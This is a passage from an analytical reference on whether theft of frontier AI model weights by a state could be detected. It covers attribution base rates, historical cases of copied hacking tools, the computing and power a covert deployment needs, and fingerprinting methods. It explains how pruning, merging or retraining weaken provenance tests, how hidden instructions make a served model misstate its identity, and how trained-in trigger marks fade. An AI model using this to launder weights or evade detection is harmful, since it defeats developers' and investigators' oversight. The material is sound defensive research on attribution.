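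Even a classifier with a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when what it is looking for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 1,000 captured samples come from a particular model and that a classifier judges each sample correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will flag about 10 samples from the model and about 50 others, so about five in six alarms will be false.

Correctly identifying the model would still be far from proving theft. If malware bears the marks of a publicly sold model, the obvious explanation is that the hackers were customers, perhaps using someone else's account. Anthropic's report describes criminals who stole customers' access keys and used them to run attacks. The marks may also come from a different model that was trained on the original's outputs, a method called distillation.

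The developer can check the first explanation by searching its records for the captured text or code. An exact match would point to an account on its service. Finding no match would be mildly suspicious if the sample was recent, but if the developer keeps records for only 30 days, they can't settle the origin of malware that surfaces two years later.

Identifying the model would be much stronger evidence of stolen weights if the developer had never released it, because it would have no customers and outsiders would have no outputs from which to distil it. The user might still have stolen access to the model rather than its weights. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model and failed each time, but contractors did get unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in the April 2026 incident. Investigators would have better tests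 than any of these if they could prompt the suspect model, but they cannot prompt one inside an intelligence service.

### Whether more zero-days would point to a theft

Outsiders might instead notice that a state's hackers had become much better, for example if a service that used to exploit a few zero-days a year began exploiting dozens. A stolen frontier model would explain the change, but so would several lawful, or at least ordinary, sources of help.

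One is a frontier model that anyone can buy access to. The FrontierCyber challenges, run by the AI security testing company Irregular, test whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Safeguards limit what ordinary customers can get from such models, but they don't stop everyone. Two of the Changsha operators who found zero-days with Claude were undergraduates. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

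Hackers could also use open-weight models, which leave no records with a developer. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it stayed that short, a stolen model would give hackers a suspicious advantage for only about half a year, after which anyone could download a comparable model. The gap may be longer for the newest abilities, since AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

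Such a rise would be weak evidence of theft. Suppose it is 60 per cent likely if the state has stolen a model and 40 per cent likely if it has not. By the method described at the beginning of this reference, an analyst who had put the chance of theft at 5 per cent should raise it only to about 7 per cent after seeing the rise.

A capability beyond that of any available model would be better evidence. OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", shows what that might look like. It applies to a model that can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. If a state's hackers did either before any model on sale or available for download could, a theft would become more plausible, but so would a secret domestic model. By December 2026 this test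 had lost some of its force, because OpenAI had launched both GPT-6.2 models, which it rated Critical.

Even counting a group's successes may become harder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used the progress another had made in breaking into a system. It warns that such attacks could further complicate attribution, since an investigator may find traces of two intruders and have to work out which did what.

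### Buckeye and Jian

States have secretly used each other's hacking tools before, and two cases show how long it can take for anyone to notice. Both involve the Equation Group, a hacking group that researchers believe is a unit of the US National Security Agency. Starting in August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the Equation Group's tools, with the last large release in April 2017. Investigators later found that Chinese groups had been using some of these tools before they were published.

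One of these groups was Buckeye, also known as APT3. It used a version of DoublePulsar, an American tool for keeping access to a computer, and delivered it with an exploit tool called Bemstour. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, dates the earliest known use to 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Its version of DoublePulsar appeared newer than the one the Shadow Brokers later released, which was further reason to think the group had another source.

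According to CBS News, Symantec identified an unknown flaw in Microsoft software in 2018, then searched its archives for earlier attacks that had used the same code and found Buckeye's from 2016. The public report came more than three years after the first known use of the tools. By then, the United States had charged three alleged members of the group, and the group's known activity had ceased in mid-2017. The tools remained in use until at least September 2018, but Symantec could not determine who was using them.

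It also could not establish how Buckeye had obtained the tools. It thought the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic, perhaps after watching an Equation Group attack. The technical evidence gave less support to the possibilities that Buckeye had taken them from a poorly secured American server or that an insider had leaked them. CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019), a memo from the team that handles computer security for EU institutions, also listed the source as unknown. Buckeye appears to have added a zero-day that it developed itself to its attack tool (Lechtik and Grossman, *UPSynergy*, 2019).

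The second case took longer to recognise as a copy, although defenders had caught the tool years earlier. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) traced an exploit used by another Chinese group, APT31, to an Equation Group original that dated from at least 2013. APT31's copy contained a component compiled in October 2014, and the group had used the finished tool, Jian, since at least 2015. The American defence company Lockheed Martin caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31.

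That attribution was correct about who used Jian but did not identify where it came from. A month later the Shadow Brokers released the American original, and for almost four years anyone could have compared the two. Itkin and Cohen, researchers at the security company Check Point, did so in February 2021 after an unusual table in Jian's code led them to the leaked files.

They first had to consider coincidence, since two groups can find the same flaw independently. They were persuaded that Jian was a copy because the two versions shared details that had nothing to do with making the exploit work, such as the same arbitrary numbers and the same meaningless two-character string. Jian also included code for Windows 2000, which had never had the flaw. The Equation Group's version had that code because it shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had apparently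 copied the code without understanding why it was there.

The same distinction would matter for a stolen AI model. Two models may find the same flaw simply because both are good at finding flaws, whereas shared peculiarities that serve no purpose are much harder to explain by chance. But the Check Point researchers, Itkin and Cohen, had copies of both tools to compare. A hacking tool has to reach its target to work, so every use risks giving a defender a copy. Stolen weights can stay on the service's own computers while only the code and messages they produce go out. Someone who captured that output would have far less to compare than Itkin and Cohen did. These are also cases that investigators solved, and nobody knows how many borrowed tools they have missed.

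How APT31 got the American files is also unknown. Itkin and Cohen thought it might have captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target, found them on a third party's network that both sides had entered, or taken them by attacking the Equation Group's own infrastructure. In the first two cases, the Americans would have delivered the tool themselves. The developer of a closed model has no reason to send its weights to a target, so finding a foreign service with a copy would be stronger evidence of theft than finding APT31 with a copied exploit was.

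## How much computing secret use needs, and who could see it

An intelligence service can keep stolen weights on its own computers, but a large number of AI chips needs a building with a large electricity supply and heavy cooling. Premise 3 is that this computing does not stand out. Whether that is true depends on how many chips the state needs and how many chips outsiders already know it has.

### A worked example

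On 1 March 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed how many chips it took to serve all its users. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers over 24 hours at the end of February. Each server had eight H800 chips, so the average was about 1,814 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, about as fast at arithmetic but with slower links between chips. According to company figures reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the models read 608 billion tokens that day and wrote 168 billion, at an average of 20 to 22 tokens a second for each answer.

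The chips wrote 168 billion tokens in a day, or about 1.94 million a second. At 20 tokens a second per answer, they were working on about 97,000 answers at any moment. Each answer in progress is called a stream here, and a stream that never paused would produce about 900 words a minute.

The company's other figures fit these totals. DeepSeek said one node could read 73,700 tokens a second or write 14,800. At those speeds, the day's reading would occupy about 95 nodes and its writing about 131, which together nearly match the 226.75 nodes. An outside team, LMSYS, came close to these speeds on 96 H100s. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 tokens a second per node for reading and 22,300 for writing.

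A stolen frontier model would probably need more computing per token than V3 or R1, but leading developers do not publish how much more. If it needed ten times as much, an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the 1,814 chips would carry about 9,700 streams, and matching DeepSeek's whole output would take about 18,000 chips. The same 1,814 chips would carry about 32,000 streams if the factor were 3, and about 3,200 if it were 30.

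Even 9,700 streams would write some 17 billion tokens a day, far more than any intelligence service's staff could read. The smaller cluster would therefore be enough to translate and summarise intercepts, unless the service had an enormous volume of them to process. DeepSeek's system had already processed more than half of the text its models read and could reuse that work, but fresh intercepts would allow less reuse. Searching for software flaws around the clock, or writing training data for a domestic model, could use many more streams.

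At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the smaller cluster costs about $87,000 a day and the larger one about $870,000. A large intelligence service could afford either.

### How newer chips change the numbers

The H800 dates from 2022–23, and newer chips produce many more tokens a second. In February 2026, an H100 running R1 produced 116 tokens a second when each user received 30, according to *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The firm's *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that the newer B300 produced 2,207 at the same speed per user, nineteen times as many, in tests that ran until July. In a rack that links 72 chips, each chip produced 7,073 tokens a second at 37 per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X*.

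The nineteenfold gain is too high. DeepSeek got about 1,070 written tokens a second from each H800 in everyday service, nine times what the benchmark got from an H100, so the gap between a well-run older cluster and the new chips is much smaller than in the benchmark. The token counts may also differ, because SemiAnalysis quotes its prices per "total tokens", which may include tokens the model reads. A more cautious guess is that a new chip does five times the work of an H800. The larger job would then take about 3,600 new chips instead of 18,000 H800s.

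Each newer chip uses more electricity, though, and how much an outsider can see depends more on electricity than on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, allow about 1 kilowatt for an H100. In *Colossus 2*, the research organisation Epoch AI gives estimates for a Memphis data centre with recent Nvidia chips that work out at 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts one B200, a chip of that generation, as about 2.5 H100s, so each B200 uses about 2.1 kilowatts. Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts (MW), or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

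The table applies these figures to the larger job, DeepSeek's full daily output from a model ten times as costly.

| Chips | Number needed | Power for the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 18,000 | 18 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Equivalent of 18,000 H100s | 38 MW |
| Recent Nvidia, each doing 5 times the work of an H800 | 3,600 | 8 MW |
| Recent Nvidia, each doing 19 times the work | 950 | 2 MW |

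For the 9,700 streams, every figure is a tenth as large. The Huawei row is the least certain, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which matters more for training than for inference. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power, yet ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 at inference because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

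### Fine-tuning and large-scale training

Fine-tuning would add little to these needs. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten survey would forbid anyone to spend more than 10²³ arithmetic operations on post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If 1,814 such chips reached 40 per cent of that speed, they would hit the treaty's limit in:

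10²³ / (1,814 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 138,000 seconds, or about 38 hours

A service could therefore adapt a stolen model over a weekend on the chips that normally run it. Small experiments need even less computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half the algorithmic innovations in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less than the capacity of eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

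Training a model from scratch takes much more computing, though how much more depends on the model. Training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million, according to Pandaily. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 64 days on the same 1,814 chips. Frontier training runs are now much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

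Training also demands more of the connections between chips. When many chips train one model, they must keep exchanging updates to the weights, whereas a group of chips that answers questions only has to take in text and send text out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference for arms control. Inspectors would limit the links out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that it could still serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Such a limit would not affect a thief who only runs the stolen model.

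### What a building gives away

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, are mostly detectable by outsiders if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Cooling is the main reason a 10 MW site could stand out in satellite images. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. A 10 MW site usually removes that heat with tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A big cooling plant beside such a small building therefore looks odd.

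A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and usually has an air-cooled chiller, a long box on the roof or the ground, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits entirely in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

Electricity use becomes less distinctive in the same way. A data centre draws nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and some American cryptocurrency mines have capacities of up to 500 MW. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many in China, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A foreign investigator would also need records from the electricity company, which is unlikely to help find its own government's secret site.

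By this measure, 18,000 H800s in one place would probably be visible as a data centre, and Huawei chips with the same capacity would be even more likely to be seen. The newest Nvidia chips could do the same work on less than 10 MW. The smaller cluster stays under 10 MW with any of these chips, because 1,814 H800s draw less than 2 MW and the Huawei equivalent draws about 4 MW.

The line is based on a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is good evidence that outsiders can find large sites, but much weaker evidence that they cannot find small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

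The paper also cannot rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it describes 100,000 as difficult to conceal. It uses chip sales to set a rough ceiling of about a million chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and the paper estimates that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest.

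### A known fleet

A state with a large AI industry can run the stolen model in a publicly known data centre rather than a hidden one, because outsiders can see the building but not which model its chips are running.

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these were in data centres abroad that Chinese companies could use remotely. The remaining 1.8 million were in China:

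| Source of the chips in China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers, chiefly Huawei | 904,000 |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 |

The worked example's 18,000 chips are 1 per cent of the estimated stock inside China, and the 1,814 chips are 0.1 per cent. Nobody can check that estimate closely enough to notice so small a share. A Federal Reserve (2026) note treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

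China's AI computing capacity grew from 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026) to 2,185 at the end of June 2026 (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026), according to official figures. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Neither report gives the numerical precision behind its figure. If it is the 16-bit precision common in AI, an exaflop is about 1,000 H100s, and China added the equivalent of 18,000 H100s roughly every six days.

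Much of this capacity also appears to be idle at any given moment. Xinhua reports a utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent for computing facilities nationwide. If the same rate applied to AI chips, China would have about 500,000 idle H100-equivalents. A companion estimate by ChinaTalk assumes that only 10 to 30 per cent of the fleet is operating at once. These rates may measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that outsiders know little about how the chips are being used.

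Satellite images suggest that buildings at the Horinger site are operating, but they cannot show whether the chips serve Huawei's customers or run a stolen model for a ministry, because the cooling fans would turn in either case. Epoch AI concluded that the first building was operating by June 2025 because construction was complete and the fans on some cooling towers left coloured smears in the images, a sign that they were turning. Later images seemed to show water vapour above the towers, and cars parked outside another building were part of the evidence that it was operating too. The first building alone has an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents, about enough for the larger job in the example.

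Someone other than the owner may be using a data centre. The chips at Colossus 2 belong to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users too, which a picture of the roof could not have shown. Epoch AI estimates who uses computing capacity in a separate database, which covers five leading developers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). An intelligence service that borrowed part of a company's data centre would not appear in that database under its own name.

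A chip's use can also change within hours. DeepSeek moves nodes from serving users to research and training at night, when fewer people need answers. By late 2026 it was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips for inference, according to TechNode (2026). A site like that would give China an ordinary reason to run inference on a very large scale all day.

Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult for an outsider to tell what work computers are doing from electricity use or similar measurements if a state was trying to mislead the observer, although temporary access to the code would help. They aim to distinguish large training runs from other work. Recognising a stolen model is harder because running it is the same kind of work as running a domestic one, so an inspector who confirmed that a building was doing only inference would still not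 know whose model it was.

The staff who load the weights would know which model was running, though, and one of them might tell outsiders, who could not learn this from any measurement of the building. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert AI projects and suggests offering them rewards and asylum for their families.

For a country like China, then, Premise 3 is strong for running or fine-tuning a stolen model, but it would fail for a secret training run on the largest scale. The 2.5 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's projection exceed ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China, so such a run would take capacity from every major company in the country.

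### A state with few chips

A state with only a few hundred advanced chips could still run the model on a small scale. Two servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a terabyte of weights. At the efficiency of the worked example they would run about 85 streams, though an installation this small would probably run fewer. Nobody would notice the purchase of two servers, but a state that wanted thousands of streams would have to buy many more chips, and the sellers could notice.

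Few companies make such chips, and large orders attract attention. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker who arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. That is not many more chips than in DeepSeek's cluster, but the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

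Other deals left traces in accounts and warehouses. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a company that had no room to store or use most of what it bought. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States later blacklisted, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Customs records can reveal a flow of servers even when nobody has identified the sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

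Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central guess is that investigations and reporting detect a quarter of the diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators may discover earlier sales only after they catch a regular smuggler and examine the records, so a state could be running its chips for years before anyone learned that it had bought them.

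A state could rent chips instead of buying them abroad. The provider would then know how much computing its customer used, and the stolen weights would be on the provider's machines. But the provider may ask few questions. ChinaTalk describes controls on remote access as weak to nonexistent and says that to learn who uses the chips, American officials would need new rules, such as a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers.

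A discovered purchase or rental of computing power is ambiguous evidence of theft, because many governments want computing power for public services or open-weight models. The evidence would be stronger if the buyer were an intelligence service with no AI programme of its own, and stronger still if the order came soon after a suspected break-in at a developer. Together, these facts could justify suspecting theft, but the same order from a Chinese cloud company would be routine.

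## Disguising stolen weights by further training

Premise 4 is that the state can alter whatever reaches outsiders so that nobody can show where it came from. It matters most if the state sells access to the stolen model or lets the public download it.

Laundering means altering stolen weights until the thief can pass the result off as its own model. A laundered model is derived directly from the stolen weights, unlike a distilled model, which has weights of its own.

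### From compression to continued pretraining

Most of the changes a state could make to disguise stolen weights are ones that developers make every day to legally downloaded models. Researchers can therefore test their detection methods on many models whose parent models they know.

Compression, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely (for example, in 4 bits instead of 16), changes the weights least. Fine-tuning usually changes them somewhat more. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, and the result lies somewhere between the original models. Continued pretraining on a large body of general text can change the weights most. Pruning deletes weights or whole parts of the network, so it doesn't fit neatly into this order.

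A state that can run the model probably has enough computing power for any of these. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would have taken the 1,814 chips of the earlier worked example about 64 days. At that rate, 700 billion tokens of continued pretraining would take about three days, or about a month for a model that needs ten times as much computing per token. The risk to the model's quality may matter more than the computing required, because the thief lacks the developer's training data, and long training on worse text can make a model lose abilities it had.

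### Reading the weights

A fingerprint is a feature that a model acquires in ordinary training and its descendants tend to keep. The most direct way to look for one is to calculate the cosine similarity between the corresponding weights of two models, which is 1 if the weights are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* for six models that various groups had made by training Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on more text. The last column of the table shows the results of their own method, explained below.

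| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Further training, in tokens | Similarity of weights | Similarity of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely moved the weights. After 700 billion tokens of further training, similarity to the original model was still 0.51, while unrelated models in the same study averaged 0.03. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports almost the same figures for direct weight comparison on the two most heavily trained models. The two studies disagree about another weight-based method, which scored 0.02 on Code Llama in one and 0.51 in the other, so how durable a fingerprint appears can depend on who measures it.

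Deliberate tampering can also defeat direct comparison without any further training, although it barely changed the results of the other methods that Tang and colleagues tried. Pruning lowered the direct-comparison score to between 0.02 and 0.03, no higher than for unrelated models.

For a stolen closed model, only the victim could make such a comparison, and only if the thief released its version or somebody smuggled out a copy.

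### Reading the activations

An investigator who has the suspect's weights can also run the model and examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network receives and turns into new lists. Some fingerprint methods feed the same texts to two models and compare their activations.

Similar activations are poor evidence that one model was derived from another. Tang and colleagues tested REEF, a method that compares activations, on 672 pairs of unrelated models, and every pair scored above the threshold for calling two models related. This was partly a statistical problem, because with 200 test texts and very long lists of activations, even random numbers scored 0.98. After the researchers corrected for this, seven independently trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Models that learn from similar text seem to develop similar activations.

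Their own method looks at how the activations change on the way through the network, which they call the computational trajectory. If h(l) is the list of activations entering layer l, the relative size of that layer's change is:

|h(l + 1) − h(l)| / |h(l)|

The fingerprint combines this ratio with its change from one layer to the next and the total distance the activations have moved since the start. It correctly sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. Similarity stayed above 0.99 after 700 billion tokens of training, but fell to between 0.83 and 0.92 after compression and to about 0.8 after merging, even though these change the weights less. Unrelated models averaged 0.25, which is still far lower.

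*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) describes a way to identify a model's family from the activations behind its refusals. Xu and Sheng average a model's activations over thousands of harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages. The direction of that difference, the refusal vector, is the fingerprint. In their main test, it matched all 76 descendants to the correct family out of six.

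Compressed models scored at least 0.97 against their parents, fine-tuned ones between 0.68 and 0.93, and merged ones between 0.67 and 0.79. Independently trained models scored close to zero. Pruning lowered scores much more than the other changes did. A pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against four other descendants of the same parent, while a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 model scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against the same four.

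This fingerprint depends on the model's tendency to refuse requests, which an intelligence service would want to remove anyway so that the model follows instructions. Two models altered to stop them refusing scored 0.47 and 0.50. Those scores are still far above the score for unrelated models, but Xu and Sheng did not test deliberate attempts to erase the vector.

### Reading the answers

If the thief sells only access to the model, outsiders can examine only its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test for this situation. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the test selects 40 to which the original model confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. The investigator asks the suspect model these questions with the options in different orders and counts how often it makes the same mistakes.

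In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on 10. As with the hacking tool Jian, shared oddities are better evidence of copying than shared competence, because any good model might answer correctly.

In tests on 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. It still worked when a model's instructions and settings were changed. Zhang and colleagues did not test suspect models that had been adapted to evade it, and they expect that someone who knew the source of the questions could make it less effective.

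The victim could use Stemma to test a served model, because it can run the original to choose the questions. Anyone else would also need the original, or at least a record of its answers. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) built such records for 94 models by asking them to name a colour, a smell, a villain and so on in one word. Forty new answers identified the right model 92.5 per cent of the time. Parikh then checked 96 services that offered open-weight models and found one selling Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. But nobody outside the developer could build such a record for a model that had never been offered to users.

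Asking a suspect model what it is doesn't help. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations. Tian also found that the company running a service could use a hidden instruction to make every substitute model tested claim to be the one the customer had paid for.

### Likeness without descent

Two models can also answer alike because they learned from the same text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured how large this effect can be. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model rated most likely to come next. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list, then averaged the result over the sentences.

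| Relationship | Average score | Roughly how many of 20 tokens match |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained on identical data | 0.48 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.39 | 11 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 7 |

Models that shared data but no weights therefore looked more alike than parents and their fine-tuned descendants. The top two averages come from only three pairs each, and after a correction for shared vocabulary they are almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. Even so, an investigator cannot tell from a high score whether two models share weights or only training data. Wu and colleagues say the method should be used to suggest leads, not as proof on its own.

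Compression barely changed this fingerprint. Its similarity was 0.92 at 8 bits and at least 0.82 at 4 bits. The effect of fine-tuning varied widely. A Qwen model that Alibaba fine-tuned scored 0.81 against its parent, but DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.29.

The same ambiguity arises with commercial models. The American company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 and has not said what it is based on. In Parikh's test, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B gave answers closer to each other's than to any other tested model's. Parikh notes that this does not show that one descends from the other. Frontier developers all train on much of the public internet, so a state accused of theft could say that its model answers like the stolen one because both were trained on the same text.

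The developer has one piece of evidence that such an answer does not explain. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's training text. Developers normally shuffle the text at random, and a model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of many training passages, then checks whether passages from later in the developer's own run tend to score higher. An independent model may have been trained on all the same passages, but its scores cannot depend on the random order the developer used.

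The effect on any one passage is tiny, so the test needs many passages, but with enough of them the result can be decisive. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and for all but six, the probability that an unrelated model would show so strong a pattern by chance was about one in 100 million or lower. The pattern also survived in a model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. There the probability of a chance match was less than one in 10,000, although finding the pattern took 256 million tokens of queries. The operator of a busy service might not notice that many, since DeepSeek's models were reading more than 2,000 times as many every day in early 2025.

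Another version of the test needs only text written by the suspect model, so it could be used on a model hidden inside an intelligence service. The developer retrains copies of its own model on a reshuffled version of the last part of the training data, then checks whether the text fits the original better than the copies. A few hundred tokens, about the length of a long email, can be enough. But in experiments with very small models, the test stopped working once the suspect model had trained on new text equal to 1 per cent of the original run. Repeating even the last part of a frontier training run would also be expensive. And if the developer's model is on public sale, a match might mean only that the text came from an ordinary customer.

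### Triggers

A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give a set reply to a trigger. Banerjee suggests a secret passphrase. The developer could enter it into any model that a state served or released and check for the trained reply.

A correct reply would be hard to explain innocently. If the reply is long and arbitrary enough, no independent model will produce it by chance. A rival that trained on the model's ordinary answers would not normally have seen the reply either, so distillation would not account for it.

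However, triggers work only if the developer can query the model, so they can't expose one that stays inside an intelligence service. If the thief sells access, the developer has to send the secret trigger through the thief's service, where staff can record it and filter the reply. A public release is much better for the developer, who can download the model and try the trigger in private.

The developer's trained-in reply may also fade. In tests in *KinGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning erased one kind of trigger and made another unreliable. A mark made of a body of knowledge lasted better than a single passphrase and reply. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their marks through compression and fine-tuning on two sets of examples. Two established trigger methods worked in 52 and 58 per cent of cases when Xu and Sheng tried them on 48 altered models.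 Methods that read the weights or activations identified the parent every time.

### How false alarms add up

A developer that suspects a theft but has no culprit in mind may test every model it can find. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models and the developer runs it on 200 of them, it will flag two on average, and there is an 87 per cent chance that it will flag at least one.

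If the list also contains one real descendant, and the test catches 88 per cent of descendants, as Stemma did, the developer can expect about 2.9 flags, of which 0.88 will be correct on average. A flagged model therefore has only about a 30 per cent chance of being the descendant. If the developer initially saw only a 5 per cent chance that the list contained a descendant, the chance that a flagged model is one falls to about 2 per cent.

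A second test can help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, only one sweep in 50 would produce an unrelated model that both tests flagged. But both tests might well flag an unrelated model for the same reason if it shares training data with the original. It would be safer to combine methods that use different evidence, such as shared mistakes and training order.

A method's measured error rate may not apply to the case at hand. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), a method that compares models' outputs caught 146 of 160 descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. In trials by Zhang and colleagues, the same method caught 19 per cent of descendants at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In many of those trials, the original model received questions as plain text, while the suspect model received them in a chat format, as it normally would from a customer. When every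 model received plain text, the best of the methods compared with Stemma caught 82 per cent of descendants.

Tian found a similar problem in tests based on the random numbers a model gives. When the reference answers came from fresh conversations and the test answers came late in a long one, an unaltered Claude Sonnet failed to match its own reference answers in 28 per cent of cases, and an unaltered Gemma failed every time. When both sets of answers followed the same conversation, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.6 per cent.

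### What changes when the owner is trying to hide

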